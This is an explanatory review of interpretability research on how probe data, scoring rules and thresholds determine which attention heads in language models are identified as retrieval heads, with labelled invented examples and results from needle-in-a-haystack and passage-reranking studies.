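# How the choice of probe data affects which attention heads and components interpretability methods identify

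## How researchers locate the parts of a model that do a task

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes, part by part. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) compares this to turning a finished program back into readable source code. Much of this research starts with localisation, the search for the components that matter for one task, such as recalling a fact or answering a question about a long document. Researchers run the model on a set of examples, called the probe data, score every component, and keep those with the highest scores. A component that is inactive on the probe data gets a low score even if it is very active on other text, so different probe data can lead researchers to a different part of the same model.

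Retrieval heads are attention heads that appear to fetch relevant information from the model's input. Researchers first identified them with an artificial test in which the model must find one short fact in a long, unrelated text. Others later searched with natural questions and identified different sets of heads.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, a block of simple units (neurons) that works on one token position at a time. The heads and the feed-forward network each compute something from the vector and add the result to it rather than overwriting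 it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and carries the output of earlier layers to later ones. At the end, the model compares the final vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit, at least roughly, into contributions from separate components.

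Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. The work of each head has two halves. The query-key half settles where the head reads. It compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and turns the matches into attention weights that add up to 1. The output-value half settles what the head writes into the residual stream once it has read. For a head at position $t$, the output is

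$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights come from one half of the head and the matrices from the other, and nothing forces the two to agree about what is useful.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate how a head's attention can differ from its effect on the output. In their example, the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the evidence is a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on the tower but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3. A researcher will pick the first head when ranking by attention and the second when ranking by contribution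 to the logit.

### Being active and being needed

Researchers intervene on the model to test whether its answer depends on a given attention head, because high attention shows only that the head was active during the task.

The simplest way to locate these parts is ablation, switching a component off and seeing what abilities the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the component's signal with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with an average taken over many texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Both methods need a control, because removing enough components of any kind will break a model. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, asked models to repeat a random passphrase buried in the text of old books. Switching off the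 87 heads that attended to the passphrase reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads did not reduce it.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal signals, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's signal with the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for each component gives a map of only those that handle the difference between the two prompts. The map leaves out components that detect that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a place, because they receive the same signal in both runs.

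Both methods can miss a component that contributes to the task. If two heads can each do the same job alone, removing one changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that compensate when a researcher disables the usual ones, and cite a case in which they restored about 70% of the lost effect. So a large drop in performance after ablation, compared with a random control, is fairly good evidence that a head matters on the texts used, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

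Induction heads show that a head's activity can be a poor guide to whether a model needs it for a task. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. For years, these heads were a leading explanation of how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this explanation in 12 models. They identified induction heads by their attention on strings of 50 random tokens repeated once, and compared them with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact encoding of the task. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the induction heads reduced it somewhat. But when the researchers spared the induction heads that also ranked among the top function-vector heads, removing the others reduced accuracy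 about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads by their causal effect on real few-shot tasks, and the induction heads by their attention on random strings. The function-vector heads therefore had both the better scoring method and the examples closer to the final test. The result shows convincingly that the induction attention pattern is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from the score and how much from the data.

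### Probe data, scoring rule and cut-off

Any search of this kind rests on three choices. Write $D$ for the probe data and $s_h(x)$ for the number that a scoring rule gives to head $h$ on example $x$. The usual procedure averages over the examples,

$$S_h(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s_h(x)$$

and then applies a cut-off, keeping either every head with $S_h(D)$ above some threshold or the $k$ heads with the highest values. A published list of heads is the joint product of $D$, $s$ and the cut-off, and a change in any of them can change the list.

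*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, points out that scores based on the size of internal signals depend heavily on the input. If the examples don't bring out a behaviour, the components behind it stay inactive and the search misses them. Causal methods also depend on the choice of data. An ablation can only reveal damage on the questions the researcher asks afterwards, and patching depends on the choice of second prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, states that the second prompt largely defines the task.

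The scoring rule can matter as much. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing how they measured the output or corrupted the input could lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. Bayram compared two rules for finding retrieval heads, both based on attention to the hidden passphrase. The two lists shared only 22% of their combined heads in Qwen2.5-7B, and 47% in OLMo-2-7B.

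Cut-offs vary the most and are discussed the least. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "retrieval head", scored each head from 0 to 1 on how often it copied the hidden fact and kept those above 0.1, about 3 to 6% of all heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same score with a cut-off of 0.01, and *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5. Between a quarter and a half of the heads that Wu and colleagues examined scored between 0 and 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.01 could let in many heads that the original study left out. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) takes the top 5% of heads instead of using a fixed threshold, but this rule returns "retrieval heads" from any model, including one that can't retrieve.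 The MIB benchmark avoids relying on a single cut-off by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combining the results.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a model has three attention heads of interest. Head A copies exact words, head B attends to whatever resembles the question, and head C turns a described fact into an answer.

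A researcher writes two probe sets of four questions each. In the exact-word set, the text states the answer word for word. For example, "The parcel arrived on 14 March" is followed by "On what date did the parcel arrive?" In the described-fact set, the question is the same, but the text reads "The courier dropped it off the day after Christmas", and the model has to produce "26 December". This text also contains a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it: "Nobody noted the date on which the letter arrived."

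Each head's score is the share of its attention that falls on the sentence containing the answer just as the model starts to reply. On the four exact-word questions, Head A scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.70. The other averages are calculated the same way. The researcher also removes each head in turn and counts how many of the four questions the model still answers correctly. With no heads removed, the model answers all four correctly in both sets.

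| Head | Score, exact-word set | Score, described-fact set | Correct without it, exact-word set | Correct without it, described-fact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies exact words | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B, attends to what resembles the question | 0.55 | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C, turns a described fact into an answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The heads rank A, B, C on the exact-word set and C, B, A on the described-fact set, even though the model is unchanged. A researcher who keeps the top two heads would select A and B using the first set and C and B using the second. With a threshold of 0.4, the researcher would select only C using the second set, and the two lists would have no head in common.

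Head B scores fairly well on the exact-word questions because the correct sentence resembles the question. When a decoy resembles the question more, much of B's attention goes to the decoy. The model's answers never depended on B, because B writes nothing that favours the correct date. A scoring rule based on what heads write would have put B near zero on both sets. Ablation also avoids the mistake of crediting B, but its results still depend on the data. Anyone who tested only on described facts would conclude that Head A is useless.

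### What happens in real models

Invented numbers can show that a ranking may flip, but not how often this happens in practice or how much it matters. Heads found on synthetic tests may not matter on realistic tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* that copying from an artificial text is a poor match for how models find information in real use. The more general question is how much the probe data determines what researchers find when the scoring rule and the cut-off stay the same.

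In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared heads chosen on synthetic prompts with heads chosen on a more realistic task in Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads. The synthetic prompts were long strings of the letters B and C in varying proportions, and the researchers looked for the heads through which those proportions influenced whether the model answered "yes" or "no". The realistic task, which was still controlled, gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. The model got 77% right, where guessing would get 50%. Removing eight heads chosen on the letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the reports themselves and 0.8 for eight random heads from the same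 layers. The synthetic search therefore found heads that matter for the realistic task, but removing them had roughly half the effect of removing those found on the task itself. Some of that effect may have little to do with weighing evidence, since both tasks end in a yes or a no. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the shared heads process the reports or only help to write the reply.

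In the same experiments, Li and colleagues first selected heads with "various" and "successful" as the two possible answers, then repeated the search with other pairs of words. The old and new sets shared 61% of their combined heads when the new pair was "yes" and "no", and 24% when it was "cat" and "dog". With "cat" and "dog" as the answers, removing the old heads still reduced the model's response to the letter counts by 38%, compared with 64% for removing the heads selected with that pair.

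## Heads that copy, found with the needle-in-a-haystack test

Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, an artificial test that was already used to grade whole models on long inputs.

### The needle test

In *Needle In A Haystack*, Greg Kamradt (2023) describes a test in which the tester places a random statement, the needle, in a long text, the haystack, and asks the model to retrieve it. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths. Kamradt ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in November 2023. One common needle is the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the tester asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

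Researchers can change the context length and the needle's depth separately, and they can check the reply by comparing its words with the expected answer. They also know exactly which tokens the answer occupies, which they need in order to score a head on whether it attends to the answer.

### From grading models to scoring heads

Wu and colleagues built three sets, each with a needle, a question and a haystack. They chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the model couldn't answer the question from memory, so a correct reply had to come from the needle. They ran each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and at each length they placed the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 runs per model.

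During each run they recorded where every head attended as the model wrote its reply. They count a head as copying a token $w$ if two conditions hold when the model produces $w$:

1. $w$ is one of the tokens in the needle.
2. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds the same token $w$.

If $k$ stands for the tokens in the needle and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copied, the head's score on one run is

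$$s_h=\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

The average over all runs is the copying score, to which Wu and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.1.

In a made-up example, the needle is "Marta hid her spare key under a flowerpot", and each word counts as one token. When asked where the key is, the model repeats the whole sentence. The table shows one head's behavior throughout the reply.

| Word the model is writing | Where the head's attention is highest | Copied? |
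|---|---|---|
| Marta | "Marta" in the needle | Yes |
| hid | "hid" in the needle | Yes |
| her | "her" in the haystack | No, outside the needle |
| spare | "spare" in the needle | Yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | Yes |
| under | "hid" in the needle | No, a different word |
| a | The first word of the whole text | No, outside the needle |
| flowerpot | "flowerpot" in the needle | Yes |

The head copied five of the eight tokens, so it scores 5/8, or about 0.63, on this run. Because the formula divides by the length of the whole needle, the score also depends on how the model words its reply. If the model had written only "under a flowerpot", no head could have scored more than 3/8.

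Heads that behave differently can have the same average. A head that copies one of the needle's eight tokens in every run averages 0.125 and passes the threshold. So does a head that copies the entire needle in 75 of the 600 runs and nothing in the others. To tell such heads apart, Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further training on long texts, 12 heads did so in every context. Others responded only to certain phrases. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks how the responding heads change from one token to the next.

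### Few heads copy, and the model needs them

Wu and colleagues examined models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In these models, 45 to 73% of the heads scored exactly zero, and very few of the 3 to 6% above the threshold copied most of the needle. *Retrieval Head* (2024), the code that Wu and colleagues released, lists the ten highest scores in Llama-2-7B-80K. The top two heads score 0.94 and 0.92, but the sixth scores 0.56 and the tenth 0.40. Wu and colleagues wrote in a preprint caption that under 5% of heads score above 0.5. The figure in the conference version is under 1%, which fits the released scores, where six of the model's 1,024 heads score above 0.5.

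To check whether the models' performance depended on these heads, Wu and colleagues switched them off, starting with the highest-scoring, and ran the test again with new needles. In Llama-2-7B-80K, removing the top 20 heads lowered the result to 63.6 out of 100, while removing 20 random heads left it at 94.7. Removing the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model in this experiment below 50, and removing 50 random heads did much less damage.

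With a few heads removed, the model gave partial answers, such as naming the park but not the sandwich. With more removed, it invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In runs with invented answers, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the text, which contribute little to the output. The partial answers suggest that several heads each copy part of the needle, and that the weaker ones can't replace the strongest. The effects of removing heads are good causal evidence that the model uses them to repeat a needle, especially since the needles were new to the model.

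### The case for "universal" and "intrinsic"

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads universal because they found some in every model they examined that could handle long texts. They call them intrinsic because the heads already exist after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the model keeps using them after later training. A model could instead have spread copying over hundreds of heads, or developed new ones when its developers extended its context.

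Later work on newer models supports the first claim. Bayram used a simpler score based on attention to the needle and found that between 4 and 9% of heads passed the threshold in Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) ran the original detection script on Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo-3 and again found high scores in only a small share of heads. But the scores were less concentrated in Qwen3 and Olmo-3, and Ma and Okazaki lowered the threshold to 0.05 for those models. With these settings, they selected 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 79 in Qwen3-8B. It seems to be widely true that a few heads copy a lot and most copy little or nothing, but the exact percentage depends on the model and the threshold.

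For the second claim, Wu and colleagues compared the scores of heads in the same position in two models. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, and 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version. It was 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that its developers apparently built from a Mistral model. Between models from different families, every correlation was below 0.1.

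Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to differences in pretraining. But the correlations would probably be close to zero even if two families retrieved information in the same way, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama need not correspond to head 19 in layer 16 of Mistral. The low correlations are a useful baseline for the high ones, but they don't show that the families work differently.

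Two studies from 2026 tested the claim by following models through long-context training. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, as further training on 200 billion tokens doubled its context to 64,000 tokens. They compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at successive checkpoints. In the first stage, 24 of the 30 stayed in the top 30, and in each later stage 28 or 29 did. By 50 billion tokens the model was passing the ordinary needle test every time, but the heads' copying scores kept rising. Liang and colleagues conclude that this training mostly strengthens heads that pretraining has already produced.

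In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained small models with different head sizes from scratch, first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144. They identified retrieval heads using the copying score and the 0.1 threshold. Nearly every head that passed the threshold after the first stage also passed after the second. In the models with the smallest heads, all the earlier retrieval heads remained, and the average number grew from four to seven. "Intrinsic" is therefore a fair description of the heads that pretraining produces, but a list made before long-context training can miss heads that form during it.

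### What the needle test builds in

All these results depend on texts in which the answer appears word for word. A head that attends to "Paris" to help the model write "France" isn't needed when the model only has to repeat a sentence. Gema and colleagues argue that detectors of this type miss such heads by construction. New texts alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the second condition requires the head to attend to the token the model is writing, so a head attending to "Paris" would still score zero on a question whose answer is "France". Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about heads that help with paraphrase or with reasoning over a relevant passage.

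The haystack is also unrelated to the needle, so no other passage looks like a plausible answer. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a head attends more to the right passage than to a similar but wrong one. A head that can do this scores near zero unless it also attends to the exact word the model is writing. A head that only matches words can score very well, because the words it matches rarely appear together elsewhere in the text.

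The test counts attention only during the reply, so a head that does its work while the model is reading the text or the question scores near zero. In Elhage and colleagues' account, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it and passes on what that token was. The induction head uses this information to find where to attend. A model could need the earlier head to copy anything at all, but that head attends to neighbouring tokens and would almost never meet the second condition. A head that links the question to the right passage before the reply begins could also be needed for copying and still score near zero.

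The method is also harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because it assumes that the answer starts immediately. Ma and Okazaki turned off Qwen3's reasoning when they scored its heads. They suspect that detection was less accurate for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning first.

Some restrictions come from the scoring rule and would apply whatever text was used. The rule counts only the position with the largest attention weight. Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the first token of the text and spreads 0.6 evenly over an eight-token needle. Each needle token gets 0.075, so the head scores zero even though most of its attention is on the needle.

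The rule can also wrongly include some heads, because it doesn't depend on what a head writes. Gema and colleagues mention research on copy-suppression heads, which suppress copying of the tokens they attend to. Such a head could meet both conditions while making the correct answer less likely.

Wu and colleagues say their retrieval heads do more than copy. They also tested the heads on questions about news articles and on step-by-step reasoning, and they give examples in which a model paraphrases a sentence about an invented place. With 100 random heads masked, the paraphrases are mostly accurate. With the top 100 retrieval heads masked, the "Whispering Forest of Lunthera" becomes the "Lunthara Woods" and "Virelia's Crescent Lake" becomes "Vire's Crest", and much of the remaining content is wrong too. These examples show that heads scored on copying also matter when the model isn't repeating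 a whole sentence. But a paraphrase still has to reproduce an invented name token by token, so we would expect some of this damage even if the heads only copied. We also can't tell from these examples whether other heads, which the needle test missed, contribute to the paraphrase.

### More needles, other models and other kinds of text

Detection results stabilize with little data. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of needles from 10 to 100, the results for Mistral-7B didn't change. In their code's documentation, they say that a few samples are enough to find some of the strongest heads, and they suggest texts of up to 5,000 tokens for anyone short of time or computing power. Ma and Okazaki used that limit. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) applies a similar test to haystacks of at most 512 tokens.

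This stability means that chance differences between needles have little effect on the average. The average could still differ on another kind of text. In the notation of the previous section, more needles give a better estimate of $S_h(D)$ only for the same kind of probe data $D$. If a head helps only with questions that the model can't answer by copying, the test will miss it with a hundred needles as well as with ten.

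The evidence for "intrinsic" has the same limit, because Wu and colleagues changed the model but kept the kind of probe data fixed. Their correlation of 0.84 is good evidence that Llama-2-7B and its long-context version use largely the same heads to repeat a needle. It doesn't show whether either model uses those heads for a natural question, or for a question that shares no words with its answer. Testing that would require keeping the model fixed and changing the probe data, which Wu and colleagues didn't do when they searched for heads. They do remark that more heads might be active in tasks that draw heavily on the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Later in 2024, *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* used a version of the copying score to compare models fine-tuned on real documents with models fine-tuned on synthetic ones.

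## Heads that attend to evidence, found with natural questions and hard distractors

The copying score misses heads that attend from the question to the relevant passage before the reply begins. Zhang and colleagues score heads on this earlier step and replace the needle test with natural questions, so their method changes the scoring rule and the probe data at once.

### Attention from the question to the relevant passage

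Zhang and colleagues put the documents first and the question after them, so that the question's tokens can attend to the documents. For a question $q$ whose relevant documents form the set $D^*$, the QR score of head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{QR}_h(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d\in D^*}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to document token $j$. In words, we add up the attention that each question token sends to the relevant documents and average over the question's tokens. If a question has three tokens and they send 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention to the relevant document, the head scores 0.3. The average over all probe questions gives the final score, and the heads with the highest averages are the QR heads.

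Unlike the copying score, the QR score counts all of a head's attention on a relevant document, even when the head spreads it thinly. It also doesn't depend on the model's reply, so a researcher needs to know which document is relevant but doesn't need a written answer. Like the copying score, it doesn't measure what the head writes into the residual stream.

Zhang and colleagues used two small sets of questions as probe data. The first has 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether chat assistants remember facts from long conversation histories. Each question depends on something the user mentioned in a single session. The second has 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them. In both sets, the irrelevant text is of the same kind as the relevant text, such as other parts of the same conversation history.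 Zhang and colleagues argue that such distractors help identify heads that can tell relevant text from irrelevant text. However, the formula has no term for distractors, so they affect the score only by taking attention away from the relevant document, since attention weights add up to 1.

### Using the heads to rank passages

The attention of QR heads can be used to search documents. Zhang and colleagues rank documents by a score, which is the attention each document receives from the question, averaged over the selected heads. They subtract the score the document gets when "N/A" replaces the question, because some documents attract attention whatever the question is. They use 16 heads for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 for a 70-billion-parameter model, about 1 to 2% of all heads.

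On LongMemEval, ranking passages with 16 QR heads from Llama-3.1-8B placed 85.6% of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 78.2% using all 1,024 heads and 63.9% using Stella, a separate model built for search. Llama's answers improved by more than 10% when the researchers gave it only the top-ranked passages instead of the whole history.

The heads also worked on tasks that differed from the probe questions. Each of the 70 probe questions needed one piece of evidence, but the LongMemEval test questions needed several. Zhang and colleagues used the same heads on CLIPPER, which asks a model to verify claims about whole books. When they ranked chapters with these heads, the top three included 93.7% of the relevant chapters, compared with 89.9% with all heads.

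Heads found with short probe texts also work on long ones, but on some data they score a few points lower than heads found with long texts. On Llama, Zhang and colleagues compared heads found in 32,000-token contexts with heads found in 128,000-token contexts, testing both at the longer length. For ranking passages from two search datasets, the heads found on shorter texts scored 63.9 and those found on longer texts scored 67.2. On LongMemEval, the scores were nearly identical, at 85.2 and 85.6.

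### Removing QR heads breaks the needle test

To test whether the model uses these heads, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QR heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, and ran the needle test. The model failed almost completely. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copy scores hurt performance much less.

The model needed the QR heads more than the copy-scored heads for the needle test, even though the researchers had found the copy-scored heads on needle data and the QR heads on natural conversations, using the 70 LongMemEval questions. A likely reason is that the model has to locate the needle before it can copy it, and the copying score doesn't count that step. The two lists shared only eight heads.

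The result was less striking in Qwen2.5-7B, where masking 16 QR heads did more damage than masking 16 copy-scored heads, but the gap narrowed at 32 heads. Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking fewer QR heads is enough to disrupt the task. The masking experiment can't separate the effect of the natural questions from that of the new formula in either model, because the two sets of heads were selected with different data and different formulas.

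### How much comes from the score and how much from the data

Zhang and colleagues also ran the QR score on needle data, which allows a comparison where only the probe data changes. They kept 16 heads from each search and used them to rank passages on LongMemEval and on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from different fields. The BEIR results use nDCG@10, which scores the top ten passages from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant ones come first. They shuffled the BEIR passages before ranking them, so these scores are lower than their main BEIR results. The LongMemEval results give the percentage of relevant passages in the top five.

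| Scoring rule and probe data | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score, needle data | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QR score, needle data | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QR score, Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QR score, LongMemEval questions | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

For Llama on BEIR, changing the score while keeping the needle data adds 3.4 points. Then changing the data to Natural Questions adds another 0.7, about 17% of the 4.1-point total gain. On LongMemEval, with LongMemEval questions as probe data, the total gain is also 4.1 points, but changing the score adds 1.9 and changing the data adds 2.2, or 54% of the gain.

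Qwen gains more from the score than from the probe data on both benchmarks. On BEIR, the score adds 3.5 points and using Natural Questions adds 1.0, so the data accounts for 22% of the combined gain. On LongMemEval, the score adds 9.0 points and using LongMemEval questions adds 3.5, so the data accounts for 28%.

On LongMemEval, most of the gain from the probe data seems to come from questions that resemble the test, rather than from natural questions in general. Natural Questions raised the result by only 0.5 points in each model, compared with 2.2 and 3.5 for LongMemEval questions. On BEIR, the two natural sets did about equally well, even though Natural Questions is one of the datasets in BEIR. The smallest differences may be noise, since three separate samples of Natural Questions gave Qwen BEIR scores between 44.2 and 44.5 with the passages in their usual order.

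The comparison doesn't include the copying score on natural questions. Without it, we can't be sure how to divide the gain between the data and the score, because the shares may depend on which change comes first. Suppose the copying score had reached 46.0 on BEIR with Natural Questions as probe data. Changing the data first would then have added 2.6 points for Llama, and changing the score afterwards would have added only 1.5. The total would still be 4.1, but most of it would be attributed to the data. Gema and colleagues ran the copying score on two kinds of probe data, but both consist of a needle hidden in unrelated text. Researchers could also run it on natural questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage.

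Zhang and colleagues' measure of success also favours the QR score. They rank passages by the attention they receive from the question, which is what the QR score selects heads for. Copy-scored heads may have most of their effect later, during the reply. So Llama's 3.4-point gain from the new score shows that QR heads are better for ranking, but it doesn't measure how much more the model relies on those heads. Measuring that would require masking heads from all four combinations and comparing the model's answers.

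### Penalising attention to distractors

A head can get a high QR score while attending even more to a wrong passage. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, propose a score that takes this into account. Let $s_h(d)$ be the attention that head $h$ sends from the question to document $d$, calculated as in the QR score. With one relevant document $d^+$ and a set of distractors $D^-$, the CoRe score is

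$$\mathrm{CoRe}_h=\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}+\sum_{d\in D^-}e^{s_h(d)/t}}$$

The score is close to 1 when the relevant document gets clearly more attention than every distractor. The constant $t$, called the temperature, sets how large the difference must be.

As an invented example, take two heads and a question with one relevant passage and two distractors. The temperature is 0.1.

| Head | Attention to relevant passage | Attention to distractor 1 | Attention to distractor 2 | QR score | CoRe score |
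|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

For head X, the three exponentials are $e^3\approx 20.1$, $e^4\approx 54.6$ and $e^1\approx 2.7$, and 20.1 divided by their sum is 0.26. For head Y, the calculation is $7.39/(7.39+1.22+1.22)\approx 0.75$. The CoRe score ranks Y above X, the reverse of the QR score's order. Ranking the passages by X alone would put a distractor at the top, whereas Y would rank them correctly.

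Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions as probe data. Each question came with one relevant passage and 49 hard distractors, which are passages that a search model had scored as similar to the question. They kept the eight heads with the highest CoRe scores. They also kept the top eight QR heads found on the same data, so their comparison changes only the scoring rule.

### The Quora result

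QR heads and CoRe heads differed most in score on Quora, a BEIR dataset in which the task is to find questions that mean the same as a given question. It contains many near-duplicates with slightly different meanings. With Qwen3-4B, QR heads scored 61.0 and CoRe heads 81.2. Averaging over all heads gave 71.3, so using all heads worked better on this task than selecting them by QR score.

The gap was 13.7 points in Mistral-7B and 7.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.3 in IBM's Granite-3.2-8B. Tran and colleagues tested copy-scored heads on Llama. These heads scored 80.1 on Quora, 5.5 points higher than the QR heads, but averaged 50.0 over BEIR, compared with 51.3 for the QR heads.

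The search model that supplied the candidates scored 86.7 on Quora, and none of these heads improved on that. The general prompt was partly responsible, because it asked for information relevant to the query, while the task was to find a question with the same meaning. When Tran and colleagues changed the prompt to match the task, the scores rose to 88.4 for Qwen's CoRe heads and 72.7 for its QR heads, which left a gap of nearly 16 points.

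Over the 15 BEIR datasets, Qwen averaged 48.6 with QR heads and 52.4 with CoRe heads. Quora and ArguAna (a dataset for finding counter-arguments) account for about 55% of that gain, but CoRe heads were still better on the other 13 datasets, by about 2 points on average. The contrastive score therefore helps in general, but most where wrong passages closely resemble right ones.

### Small changes to the score matter

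The temperature has a larger effect than one might expect. When $t$ is large compared with the differences in attention, the CoRe score is approximately

$$\mathrm{CoRe}_h\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{s_h(d^+)-\bar{s}_h}{t}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of documents and $\bar{s}_h$ is the head's average attention per document. With 50 documents, this average can't exceed 0.02, because the attention weights add up to at most 1. The distractors then hardly matter, and the score ranks heads almost as the QR score does.

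This probably explains the results for Mistral. At a temperature of 0.1, its CoRe heads averaged 48.8 on BEIR, about the same as its QR heads (48.9). At 0.001, the CoRe heads averaged 50.9. Tran and colleagues say that many heads in Mistral attend strongly to both the relevant passage and the distractors, and that the higher temperatures failed to pick out the good ones.

Llama showed the opposite pattern on Quora. Its CoRe heads scored 82.3 at a temperature of 0.1 but 74.5 at 0.01 and 0.001, no better than its QR heads, so their advantage on Quora depends on the temperature. The BEIR average fell by only about half a point. Tran and colleagues chose the temperature for each model using separate questions from Natural Questions, not the test data.

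They also tried simpler ways to compare attention to relevant and irrelevant passages, using the same kind of probe data. For Qwen, subtracting attention to irrelevant passages from attention to relevant ones gave a BEIR average of 49.8, compared with 52.4 for the CoRe score. Dividing relevant by irrelevant attention gave 18.0. A ratio becomes very large when a head barely attends to the distractors, even if it also attends little to the relevant passage. In Mistral, the same ratio worked nearly as well as the CoRe score, with 50.6 against 50.9.

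### Comparisons by other researchers

*HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared the same families of heads while developing their own ranking methods. The average nDCG@10 scores below are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different datasets and candidate passages.

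| Study and model | Copy-scored heads | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 40.5 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 44.3 |
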